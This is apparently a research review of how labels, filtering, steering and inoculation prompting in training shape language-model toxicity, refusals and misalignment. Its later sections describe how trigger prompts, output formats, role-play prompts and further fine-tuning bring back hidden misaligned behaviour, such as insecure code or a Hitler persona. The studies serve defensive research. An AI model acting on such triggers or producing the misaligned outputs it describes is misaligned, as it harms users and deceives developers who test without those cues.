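The most important difference is probably how strict the "good" label was. Only sentences that scored below 0.00056 got it, which was about the cleanest 5 percent. The "bad" label therefore covered nearly all ordinary prose as well as the insults. The conditional model learned grammar and facts from the whole corpus, then imitated the cleanest sentences when generating text. A filter that kept only those sentences would have left very little to train on.

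So the result supports the narrower conclusion that labels let a developer set a very high standard without throwing most of the text away. It doesn't show that training on the insults helped. One could test that by deleting the clearly toxic sentences, keeping the labels on everything else, and seeing whether the toxicity score changes. If it stayed at 0.0011, the toxic text would have contributed nothing.

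Detoxify both labelled the text and graded the samples, so the scores also favour methods that do well by its standard. Korbak and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by the same grade. An average of 0.0011 is close to the score Detoxify gives clean prose, so small differences at that level may reflect blandness as much as civility.

### Labels from the start or added late

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the labels work as well when introduced partway through training. They took ordinary models that had finished 50 or 90 percent of training and used the scored text for the rest. None of the five methods, when added late, matched conditional training from the start. On personal data, where lower scores are better, training that way from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best model that switched at 50 percent and 0.0023 for the best one that switched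 at 90 percent.

The paper gives three different lengths for the shorter run: 300 million tokens, 330 million and 3.3 billion. The right figure is almost certainly 330 million, which is about ten percent of the 3.32 billion training budget. The 3.3 billion figure would be the entire budget, so it must be a mistake, although Korbak repeats it in the later thesis. The paper also calls early labelling two to three times as effective as the shorter run, but 0.0023 is only 1.8 times 0.0013.

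The difference was larger under attack. On personal data, the attacker needed ten rounds to bring the model with early labels to the score that a model with late labels reached after one round.

Korbak and colleagues argue that it's easier to learn good behaviour at the outset than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. That may be right, but the models with late labels also had only a half or a tenth as much labelled text. Adding new tokens to a trained model also made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens of training, which is almost a third of the shorter run.

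Minder and colleagues trained models to predict exactly the same text, with moral comments added either throughout pretraining or only at the end. They then tested the models on dilemmas in which one choice was risky, such as deceiving someone. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as comments throughout against prompts designed to get around refusals.

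Timing therefore seems to matter in itself for some behaviour, and possibly more at larger scale. But comments that explain what is wrong with a text contain much more information than a label of "good" or "bad", so the result may not hold for labels.

### More labels and larger models

Korbak and colleagues trained on less than a thousandth as much text as developers use for current models. Later experiments are larger, but they also change the method, and none repeats the comparison of all five.

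Castillo and colleagues replaced the two labels with 844 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Their labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into features people can describe. During training, each stretch of text comes with a list of features it has and some it lacks. With so many labels, a developer doesn't have to decide before training what counts as bad.

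The model also receives the labels through a separate channel that the text cannot change. Castillo and colleagues sometimes spliced unrelated passages together, so that the preceding text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

They compared a 400-million-parameter version with an ordinary design trained on the same data. A language model rated how strongly a requested concept showed in the replies, from 0 to 2. After prompt attacks meant to remove the concept, the labelled model still scored between 1.25 and 1.50. The ordinary design scored at most 0.83 with any steering method. The experiment tested steering towards general concepts, so it is evidence that labels can be powerful controls, but not that they reduce toxicity better than a filter.

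Detailed labels also take a lot of computation. Korbak and colleagues expected labelling to take little compared with pretraining, because a small classifier can do it. Castillo and colleagues used 5 to 10 percent of their computation on labels, and the share was that low only because they reused the same text so often. Labelling fresh text throughout would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining.

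*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, making up 5 percent of their length, and never in safe ones. During generation, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to lead to the token, so the text needs no good label in front of it. But as Minder and colleagues describe it, the project also filtered and rewrote web text and added examples of refusals, so the finished model's behaviour can't be attributed to the token alone.

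### A judge during pretraining

A label can only describe text that already exists. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) instead had a stronger model judge what the new model wrote during pretraining, a method they call Self-Improving Pretraining.

It splits each document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow. The second part has up to three kinds of candidate: the original text, a safer rewrite by the stronger model, and the new model's own attempts. The judge rates them for safety and quality. Training then either raises the probability of the best candidate or, in the most successful version, raises its probability relative to that of the worst. Early on, the new model's attempts are poor, and the original or the rewrite usually rates highest. Later, the model's attempts rate highest more often.

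Keeping the unsafe opening trains the model to move from bad text to good. A filter would remove such openings, and ordinary training would teach the model to continue them with more unsafe text.

Tan and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, starting from either pretrained or random weights. In the table, safety is an average over five tests. Quality is how often another model rated the trained model's responses to ordinary prompts above those of the original pretrained model.

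| Training | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretrained model | 76.9 | 50.0 |
| Continued on a more strictly filtered corpus | 77.0 | 49.0 |
| Continued on text selected as unsafe | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Continued on rewrites | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| Continued with the judge, 16 attempts and the original | 91.1 | 73.6 |
| Continued on its own attempts, no judge | 99.5 | 2.0 |
| From scratch, ordinary training | 85.2 | 1.3 |
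| From scratch on rewrites | 96.7 | 1.6 |
| From scratch with the judge, one attempt and a rewrite | 97.5 | 32.4 |

The model that scores safest in the table was trained on its own attempts without a judge, and it collapsed into producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. These scored as almost perfectly safe on the safety tests. The same effect may explain why an ordinary model trained briefly from scratch looks safer than the original pretrained one. It also gives more reason to doubt the unlikelihood model's robustness.

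In the runs from scratch, training on rewrites gave 11.5 of the 12.3 points gained in safety. The judge mainly improved quality. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining, especially when the model has to write its own attempts. Training on rewrites alone would be faster, but it left the quality of the text almost as low as ordinary training did.

The grading was somewhat more independent than in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter model judged safety during training and a different, 120-billion-parameter model graded the results, but both used the same written instructions. On Gehman and colleagues' prompts, 87.1 percent of continuations were safe after ordinary continued training, compared with 96.0 percent after training with the judge.

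Tan and colleagues did not test control tokens, but they suggest them for developers who sometimes want unsafe text, such as a villain's lines in a film script. They used their filtered corpus only in continued training, after the model had already learned from unsafe text, and not in the runs from scratch. The experiment therefore doesn't compare a model that learned to steer away from unsafe text with one that never saw it.

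## Whether seeing bad text beats never seeing it

Conditional training beat filtering in the comparison by Korbak and colleagues, but this may be because its good label was very strict. Other researchers have more directly varied how much bad text a model sees. Some labelled the bad text and others did not, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### Filtering lowers toxic output and recognition together

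Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 at several thresholds, each time removing the documents with a Perspective score above the threshold. They trained a separate model on each filtered dataset, without labels.

They measured toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts without training the models further. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text. A recognition score of 100 means the model ranks every toxic text above every harmless one, and 50 is no better than chance. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, and DynaHate consists of examples written to fool classifiers.

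| Documents removed | Corpus kept | Toxicity probability | Recognition, ToxiGen | Recognition, DynaHate (round 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | 49.6% | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 90.6 | 83.9 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 |

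The strictest filter more than halved toxicity probability. It lowered recognition by less than one point on ToxiGen but by almost nine on DynaHate, and most of the DynaHate drop came between the two strictest thresholds. A filter at 0.7 reduced toxicity probability by a sixth and lowered the DynaHate score by only 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on labelled examples apparently makes up for most of the missing exposure to toxic text, except on the hardest texts. The same filters had a similar but weaker effect when applied to the Pile.

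About 24 percent of the C4 text used to train the unfiltered model scored above 0.5 for toxicity, whereas *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reported 0.6 percent for C4. Longpre and colleagues had left out the word-list filter normally applied to C4, which would have removed 21 percent of the corpus. The two teams may also have scored long documents differently.

Before any further training, models that had seen less toxic text also produced less of it. The case for exposure therefore depends on whether learning more about toxicity during pretraining helps later.

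### Adding 4chan posts, then steering

Li and colleagues tested this with models of about 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed at about 20 billion tokens and added unlabelled 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 25 percent of the training data. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds.

They then used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes.

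1. The model reads texts that people have rated as toxic or harmless. The researchers record the activity of each of its 384 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens.
2. For each head, they train a probe, a simple classifier that separates toxic texts from harmless ones by drawing a flat boundary through the head's activity. The probe gives a direction that corresponds to toxicity.
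3. They select the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. While the model writes, they shift the activity of these heads away from the toxic direction, at a weak, medium or strong setting.

So people do label some text as toxic, but only after pretraining, and the probes needed fewer than 9,000 labelled texts.

The table gives average toxicity scores from Perspective API, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 3,000 ToxiGen prompts and 3,000 of Gehman and colleagues' web prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

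| Model | ToxiGen prompts | Web prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, asked to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Labelled with scores (MEDA) | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Labelled with sentences (INST) | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
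| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, asked to be respectful | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Steering made the clean model less toxic too, so it is fairer to compare the two models when both are steered. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 20.1 on web prompts. The clean model needed medium steering to reach about the same score, and it then had a higher loss and was still much more toxic on ToxiGen prompts. At this level of steering, exposure to 4chan clearly helped.

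With more steering, the advantage held only on ToxiGen prompts. The clean model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering had almost the same loss and were about equally toxic on web prompts (13.3 and 14.3), but on ToxiGen prompts the clean model scored 19.8 and the 4chan model 8.2. The posts came from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, so the model may have learned mainly about hostility towards groups, which is what ToxiGen tests. Li and colleagues also trained probes on ToxiGen texts, which could make the steering work best on that kind of prompt.

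The lowest score in the table, 2.6, is not very informative because the strong steering that produced it also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The steered model's loss was 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, compared with about 14 without steering.

With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to about 10 percent. It increased at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues chose the 10 percent model for the table because it did best, so its results there look slightly better than they should.

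The two labelled models used the methods of Prabhumoye and colleagues. On ToxiGen prompts, labels worked about as well as strong steering of the clean model and gave a lower loss, but they barely helped on web prompts. Weak steering of the 4chan model did better than either kind of label. The comparison includes no labelled model with steering, so it doesn't show that unlabelled exposure beats labelled exposure. It is also unclear whether the labelled models trained on the 4chan posts. A model trained on labelled 4chan posts and then steered would be a useful addition.

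Exposure also made some other methods of reducing toxicity work better, but not all. A prompt asking for respectful text almost halved the 4chan model's toxicity on web prompts but had no effect on the clean model's. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on web prompts was 13.0 with 10 percent 4chan text and 29.7 without it. After fine-tuning on example answers alone, the scores were 25.8 and 28.0, so exposure made little difference.

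### Why exposure might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. If each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and there are more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. They measure how entangled concept *i* is by its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

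Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length one. The value is 0 if $v_i$ is at right angles to all the other directions and 1 if it coincides with one of them.

Overlap causes side effects. Steering away from toxicity with strength α also shifts the activity along the direction for concept *j* by

$$-\alpha\,(v_{\text{toxic}} \cdot v_j)$$

Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for heated argument. Removing 10 units of toxicity then also removes 8 units of heated argument, and the model gets worse at writing about politics or sport. If the overlap were 0.3, the model would lose only 3 units of heated argument, and the developer could steer harder before it got worse at writing ordinary text.

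To test whether rare concepts are more entangled, they trained a tiny model that had to store 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. Even perfect spacing would leave an overlap of 0.43, and the average overlap was about 0.8. When they made one group of patterns rare in the training data, those patterns overlapped more with the others. Their overlap fell towards the average as they added more examples of that group.

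The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Probes for toxicity were more accurate in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average. The difference was larger among the most accurate heads, which matter most because steering uses only the best 30. Li and colleagues also found that about 11 of the 50 tokens closest to the 4chan model's toxic direction were toxic, compared with 6 of 50 for the clean model. These results show that toxicity became easier to detect, but not that it overlapped less with other concepts, which the researchers measured only in the tiny model.

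### Safety Pretraining: filtering alone and tags alone

*Safety Pretraining* describes an experiment in which filtering seems to have made a model less safe. The researchers scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them, and then trained every model to refuse harmful requests. Nearly all the models they report on then looked safe, with at most 1.6 percent of harmful requests succeeding. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which often weakens refusals, and tested them again.

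| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no labels | 38.8% |
| Only documents at level 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents from levels 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on levels 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on the refusals | 23.0% |
| The same, with generation that avoids the warning tag | 8.3% |

Filtering alone raised the rate by 5 percentage points. *Safety Pretraining* attributes this to the model not learning how to respond to unsafe text because it has never seen any. That is plausible, but the increase is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. A loss of general ability doesn't explain it, since the unfiltered model averaged 42.8 percent on ordinary benchmarks and the filtered one 42.7 percent.

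This is consistent with the finding that filtered models write less toxic text. Longpre and colleagues measured what models write after pretraining, whereas these figures measure how well refusals survive further training. A model that rarely writes insults unasked could still readily comply when someone asks for help with a crime.

The large improvements came from new text that discusses unsafe subjects responsibly. A rewritten document might have a parent explain a lynching to a child, for example, and the refusals show an assistant politely declining a harmful request. So the experiment suggests that models benefit from learning *about* harmful things. It gives much less reason to think that they need the original harmful text. (The paper calls the moral lessons the largest gain, and its text gives the rate after adding them as 20.0 percent, although the chart shows 23.0. With either figure,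 the refusals helped more.)

None of the reported tests isolates the effect of the warning tags. One method of generation avoids the tag by discarding, at each step, the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to it. This reduced the success rate from 23.0 to 8.3 percent after the maths training, and from 28.8 to 11.6 percent in base models, which had no refusal training. Both reductions are large, but they came in addition to any effects of the rewriting, refusals and moral lessons.

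Another comparison probably combines the effect of tags with the effect of all the rewritten and added text. Models with tags in pretraining had a success rate of about 8 percent, and models that got tags only in fine-tuning had a rate of about 30 percent. The 8 percent matches the result for the full method, which includes that text, while the other models had standard pretraining. The tests of how many tags to insert also kept that text in place.

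A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varied when the safety measures began. Base models were safest with ordinary generation when the measures started partway through pretraining, but an early start worked best with generation that avoids the tag. The second result is easier to explain, since a model that has to predict when a tag is coming probably benefits from more practice with tags.

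### Marking dangerous knowledge and refusing without the mark

Knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm poses a different problem, because it is closely related to useful science. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose Token Inoculation, which trains a model on the dangerous material with a label attached. It builds on inoculation prompting, which fine-tunes a model on bad examples under a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour stays tied to the prompt.

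They started from finished assistant models and trained them in two stages.

1. The model continues pretraining on biology papers, with a special token in front of every sentence that scores as hazardous. In the main version, about 40 percent of the sentences get the token.
2. The model trains on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token placed before the answer. It also sees 500 of these questions without the token, followed by a refusal. Ordinary conversations and simple science questions make up the rest of the data.

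The company running the model never supplies the token, so the model should refuse. The comparison with plain refusal training is the most useful, because that method uses the same refusals and ordinary data but leaves out the hazardous answers. The figures below are for a 14-billion-parameter model tested on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
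|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning (RMU, the best such method) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Plain refusal training blocked more of the hazardous questions, but the model also refused many harmless ones. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 after Token Inoculation.

Lee and colleagues measure the selectivity of refusals as

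$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of harmless questions refused}}{\text{share of hazardous questions refused}}$$

Selectivity is 0 for a model that refuses hazardous and virology questions equally often, and 1 for a model that refuses only hazardous questions. When the models had to write their own answers, those given plain refusal training refused 94.7 percent of hazardous questions and 48.2 percent of virology questions, a selectivity of 0.49. Those given Token Inoculation refused 87.9 and 30.1 percent, a selectivity of 0.66. However, at least one of three judging models found usable hazardous detail in 6.9 percent of responses to hazardous questions after Token Inoculation, compared with 3.5 percent after plain refusal training.

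Plain refusal training may also be a weak baseline. Its results varied greatly between the three runs, and the ordinary training data contained no harmless virology questions to teach the model when not to refuse. Adding some could have made the model's refusals much more selective without teaching it any hazardous answers.

Marking the papers reduced the share of hazardous questions the model answered. It answered 36.9 percent after continued pretraining on the papers without marks and 17.9 percent when the papers were marked, with the same token fine-tuning afterwards in both cases. Its score on virology fell only from 50.4 to 48.2 percent. This is one of the few direct comparisons of labelled and unlabelled exposure to the same text.

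### Does more knowledge make refusals more selective?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model can refuse more precisely if it has learned the answer it refuses to give. To test this, they ran the fine-tuning stage 25 times from the same starting point, varying the share of correct answers after the token from 30 to 100 percent and keeping the refusals and ordinary data the same. They then supplied the token and measured how many hazardous questions each model could still answer.

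Models that knew more tended to refuse more selectively. Across 24 runs, the rank correlation between knowledge and selectivity was 0.54, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. This leaves out one run that fell outside the study's limits for refusals.

The test is somewhat weaker evidence of cause and effect than it appears. The researchers controlled the share of correct answers, but the correlation is with the knowledge each model ended up with, and other differences between runs could affect both knowledge and refusals. In a version with longer written answers, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with measured knowledge and 0.52 with the share of correct answers, over only 15 runs. The second correlation is less affected by this problem because the researchers set the share themselves, and it is also positive.

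Teaching a model false answers is also different from never teaching it the subject. A model that has learned many wrong answers may refuse badly because it is confused, while one that had never read about the subject might behave differently. All the models in these tests had already been through ordinary pretraining, and the main one still answered 80.4 percent of the hazardous questions when given the token. The experiment therefore compares models with different amounts of knowledge and includes none that lacked it from the start.

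### Filtered models that learn to refuse better

Rathi and Radford did train models that lacked the knowledge from the start, using medicine as the stand-in, and got the opposite result. They pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on text filtered in several ways, trained them to chat, then fine-tuned them to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. They did not label medical text in any model's pretraining data.

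| Medical text in pretraining | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Few |
| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | About twice the baseline | Few |
| Medical tokens masked from the loss but still visible | Slightly below the baseline | Few |
| Whole medical documents deleted | Only slightly more than for ordinary requests | Many |

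The model that had never read a medical token was the best at learning when to refuse. Rathi and Radford suggest that it learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, an easy rule that doesn't require understanding medicine.

This may also explain why deleting whole documents worked so badly. Many medical words also appear in other documents, such as a novel with a hospital scene, so they remain partly familiar to the model. Loss masking also keeps the words familiar. Removing knowledge therefore made refusal easier only when the model had almost never seen the medical vocabulary.

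### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in what the models had to avoid, whether it had a label, and what happened after pretraining.

| Experiment | Unwanted text | Label in pretraining | Effect of more exposure or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic web pages | No | More toxic output, better recognition |
| Li and colleagues | 4chan posts | No | More toxic at first, less toxic after steering |
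| *Safety Pretraining*, filtering test | Unsafe web pages | No | Refusals survived slightly better |
| Lee and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Yes, in continued pretraining | More selective refusals |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text | No | Fewer refusals than with medical tokens removed |

Toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words. A sentence telling someone to go back where they came from contains no word that a filter would have removed from the rest of the corpus, so a model trained on the filtered text can't recognise it by unfamiliar words. Rathi and Radford use this argument to explain why their result differs from those on toxicity. It suggests that exposure is more useful for learning to avoid a tone than for learning to avoid a subject.

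But hazardous biology is also a subject, and there more knowledge seemed to help, probably because the models had to make a much finer distinction. Health questions are easy to tell from ordinary requests, but hazardous biology is harder to tell from ordinary virology. In the model's internal activity, 43 percent of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90 percent of the hazardous ones.

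Rathi and Radford found a similar limit in their models. Simple probes could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. The probes did much worse at separating two branches of medicine, neurology and infectious disease. A model that had never read any virology would therefore probably refuse all questions about it, including harmless ones. That may be acceptable to a developer willing to give up the field.

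None of the toxicity experiments included a model that had seen no toxic text. Even the "clean" model of Li and colleagues was trained on C4, which contains some. Their result therefore supports adding a moderate amount of toxic text to data that already contains a little, and the benefit shrank when the added share went above 10 percent. That figure probably doesn't apply directly to other corpora, because the added text came from 4chan, where toxicity is far more concentrated than on ordinary toxic web pages. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

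Training on unlabelled toxic text made base models more toxic in both experiments that measured it. The benefit appeared only when a later step used what the model had learned. It was large when that step was steering or training on pairs of better and worse answers, and small when it was training on example answers alone. Developers who plan to release a base model, or to fine-tune it only lightly, therefore have good reason to filter out toxic text, while those who plan to steer the model or train it on preferences have some reason to keep a little.

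Loss masking, as Wang and colleagues used it, may improve a model's recognition of toxic text without first making the model much more toxic. Nobody has yet steered a model trained this way, so it isn't known whether including toxic text in training without teaching the model to produce it gives the same advantage as training on the 4chan posts did.

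## Whether prompts or later training bring the behaviour back

Labels don't take away a model's ability to write bad text. They tie that text to a context, so the model avoids it only while the context looks like one for good text. Without a label, the model has to infer from the prompt *x* which kind of text it is in, and Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)} = \frac{p(\text{bad})}{p(\text{good})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{bad})}{p(x \mid \text{good})}$$

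Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on bad text, so it misbehaves on about one ordinary question in a thousand. A test with a few hundred questions will probably find no misbehaviour. But if a prompt contains something 200 times as common in the bad training text as in the good, the odds rise to 1 to 5, and the model misbehaves about 17 percent of the time.

The bad behaviour could return in four ways.

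- **Someone supplies the label.** The model then does what it learned to do after that label.
- **A prompt resembles the label.** It may share a few words or a sentence pattern with the label, even if it means something else.
- **The surrounding text implies the label.** The prompt looks like the text that the label used to accompany.
- **Later training weakens the tie.** Fine-tuning can raise the starting odds of bad text or change what the label means to the model.

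Starting the model from a good label makes the first three harder but not impossible. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment, the automated attacker couldn't remove the good label but still found prompts that raised average toxicity to 0.16.

Most of the evidence below comes from fine-tuning finished assistants, and more of it concerns harmful advice and insecure code than toxicity. It is unclear how well this evidence applies to labels in pretraining.

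### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Both groups add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples and leave the request out when the model is in use. This is a form of conditional training in which the request serves as a plain-English label for bad text, and good text has no label.

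In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on harmless traits. They fine-tuned models on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, with a system prompt (the developer's instructions before the user's message) telling the model to speak Spanish. When they tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an ordinary system prompt that also asked for brevity, 75 percent of its answers were in English capitals. When the training prompt had asked for capitals instead, 96 percent were in Spanish with normal lettering. No training example had shown either combination. The 75 percent figure fell to 35 percent when the test prompt did not ask for brevity.

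The more important use is against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues took three datasets that cause this and added a system prompt calling the assistant malicious and evil. The broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

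They argue that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. Ordinary training pushes a token's logit up by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If a flawed line of code has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.6 after one that asks for malice, the initial push falls from 0.99 to 0.4. The effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Prompts containing the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while one that only called the model evil was much less effective.

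Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models could still learn something useful from the flawed examples.

| Training examples | Unwanted behaviour | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the test shown | Cheating on tests | More correct programs and less cheating |
| Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambience always means a high rating | Rating by that mention alone | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
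| Maths answers praising a user who is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Less agreement with most prompts that called the user correct |
| Toxic but persuasive Reddit replies | Harassment | Less harassment with four of five prompts |

The Reddit experiment is closest to the rest of the research on toxicity. It trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 24,000 replies with an average harassment score of 0.36 out of 1. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply during training worked better as inoculation than milder requests, and asking for a reply that would set off a moderation system didn't work at all. The comparison model was trained without such a request, and the instruction to be respectful came only at the test.

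Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. But small changes in wording could still make a prompt much less effective, as happened in the maths task when "Respond as if" replaced "Behave as if".

Both groups also checked whether prompts could still bring out the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that this was fairly easy. Their inoculated models gave misaligned answers again when a system prompt described them as evil, and to some extent when it only mentioned writing code, even secure code. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models followed requests for the bad behaviour more readily after inoculation than after ordinary fine-tuning. But when asked to be mean, their inoculated Reddit model gave less harassing replies than a model trained on the same examples without inoculation.

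### Passing the standard test

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied prompts that a developer wouldn't think to test. They asked eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, each in its ordinary form and again with some feature of the bad training examples. A language model judged the answers.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as before on a general test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to ask about a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

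The researchers then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In the second version of the test, they used a system prompt to tell the model to put its answer inside a Python template.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, ordinary | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

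The odds formula gives a likely reason. The added conversations showed the model how to behave in conversation, but presumably few of them looked like a Python template, so that format still strongly indicated a bad example. This would also explain why GPT-4o misbehaved almost as often with 20 percent insecure code as with 90 percent. Nobody had added a label in these two experiments, but the subject and format served as one.

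Inoculation prompting left similar triggers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment with the prompt about malice, and up to 31 percent of answers were misaligned under some of the system prompts they tried. Several of those system prompts were harmless, such as instructions to be honest or to seek the truth. These had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the inoculated training must have caused the misalignment.

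How strongly prompts brought the behaviour back varied a lot. Another dataset contained 90 answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, each in a distinctive format. Given that format, models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31 percent of the time. An inoculation prompt about role-playing an unexpected character reduced this to 1 percent or less in seven of ten training runs. Putting the same prompt back raised it to almost 100 percent, far above the rate without inoculation. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could bring the persona back. For one related prompt, the rate ranged from zero to 90 percent across runs. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close copies of that prompt brought the persona back.

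These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's experience. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report in which inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and the company has since used the method to train Claude models. One difference is that Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation prompt. Another is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, while Dubiński and colleagues had mostly used answers the model hadn't written. They therefore had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and trained it on those. Under the training prompt, 11.6 percent of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's wrong answers. Prompts that only resembled the training prompt no longer had any effect. The benefit was small for Qwen3-32B,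 however.

Anthropic's models also reason in writing before they answer. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's wrong answers, 18.4 percent of its own answers were misaligned under the training prompt. The figure fell to 3.1 percent when the training examples came from a reasoning model and included its written reasoning, which presumably explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the answers, the figure was 6.3 percent. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from something other than the content of the reasoning, perhaps the format or the kind of answer that a reasoning model writes.

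### How much of this is the meaning of the prompt?

If a model ties its behaviour to whatever accompanied the training examples, a prompt that has nothing to do with the behaviour might suppress it too. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that this explains part of inoculation's effect. When every training example begins with the same sentence, a model can learn to show *all* the new behaviour only after that sentence. Removing the sentence for the test then makes the bad behaviour rarer, whatever the sentence meant.

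They repeated seven experiments from the two original papers, plus two variants with an added trait, using irrelevant training prompts such as a fact about the planet Venus. In seven of these nine comparisons, the irrelevant prompts moderately or strongly suppressed at least one trait. One comparison was inconclusive, and in the last, with Spanish and capitals, the irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more.

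Riché and Warncke also found that inoculation often suppressed the behaviour the developer wanted to keep. In one experiment, they trained a model to answer playfully and in French, with a fixed prompt asking for playfulness. Both traits became rarer, although the prompt hadn't mentioned French. Wording the request thousands of different ways brought back most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. In most other experiments, varying the wording also brought back much of the unwanted trait, and with insecure code it cancelled the benefit of inoculation entirely.

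They also raise an objection about prompts that describe exactly what the training examples show. A model that already follows such a prompt perfectly learns nothing from the examples, so the method prevents all learning instead of making it selective.

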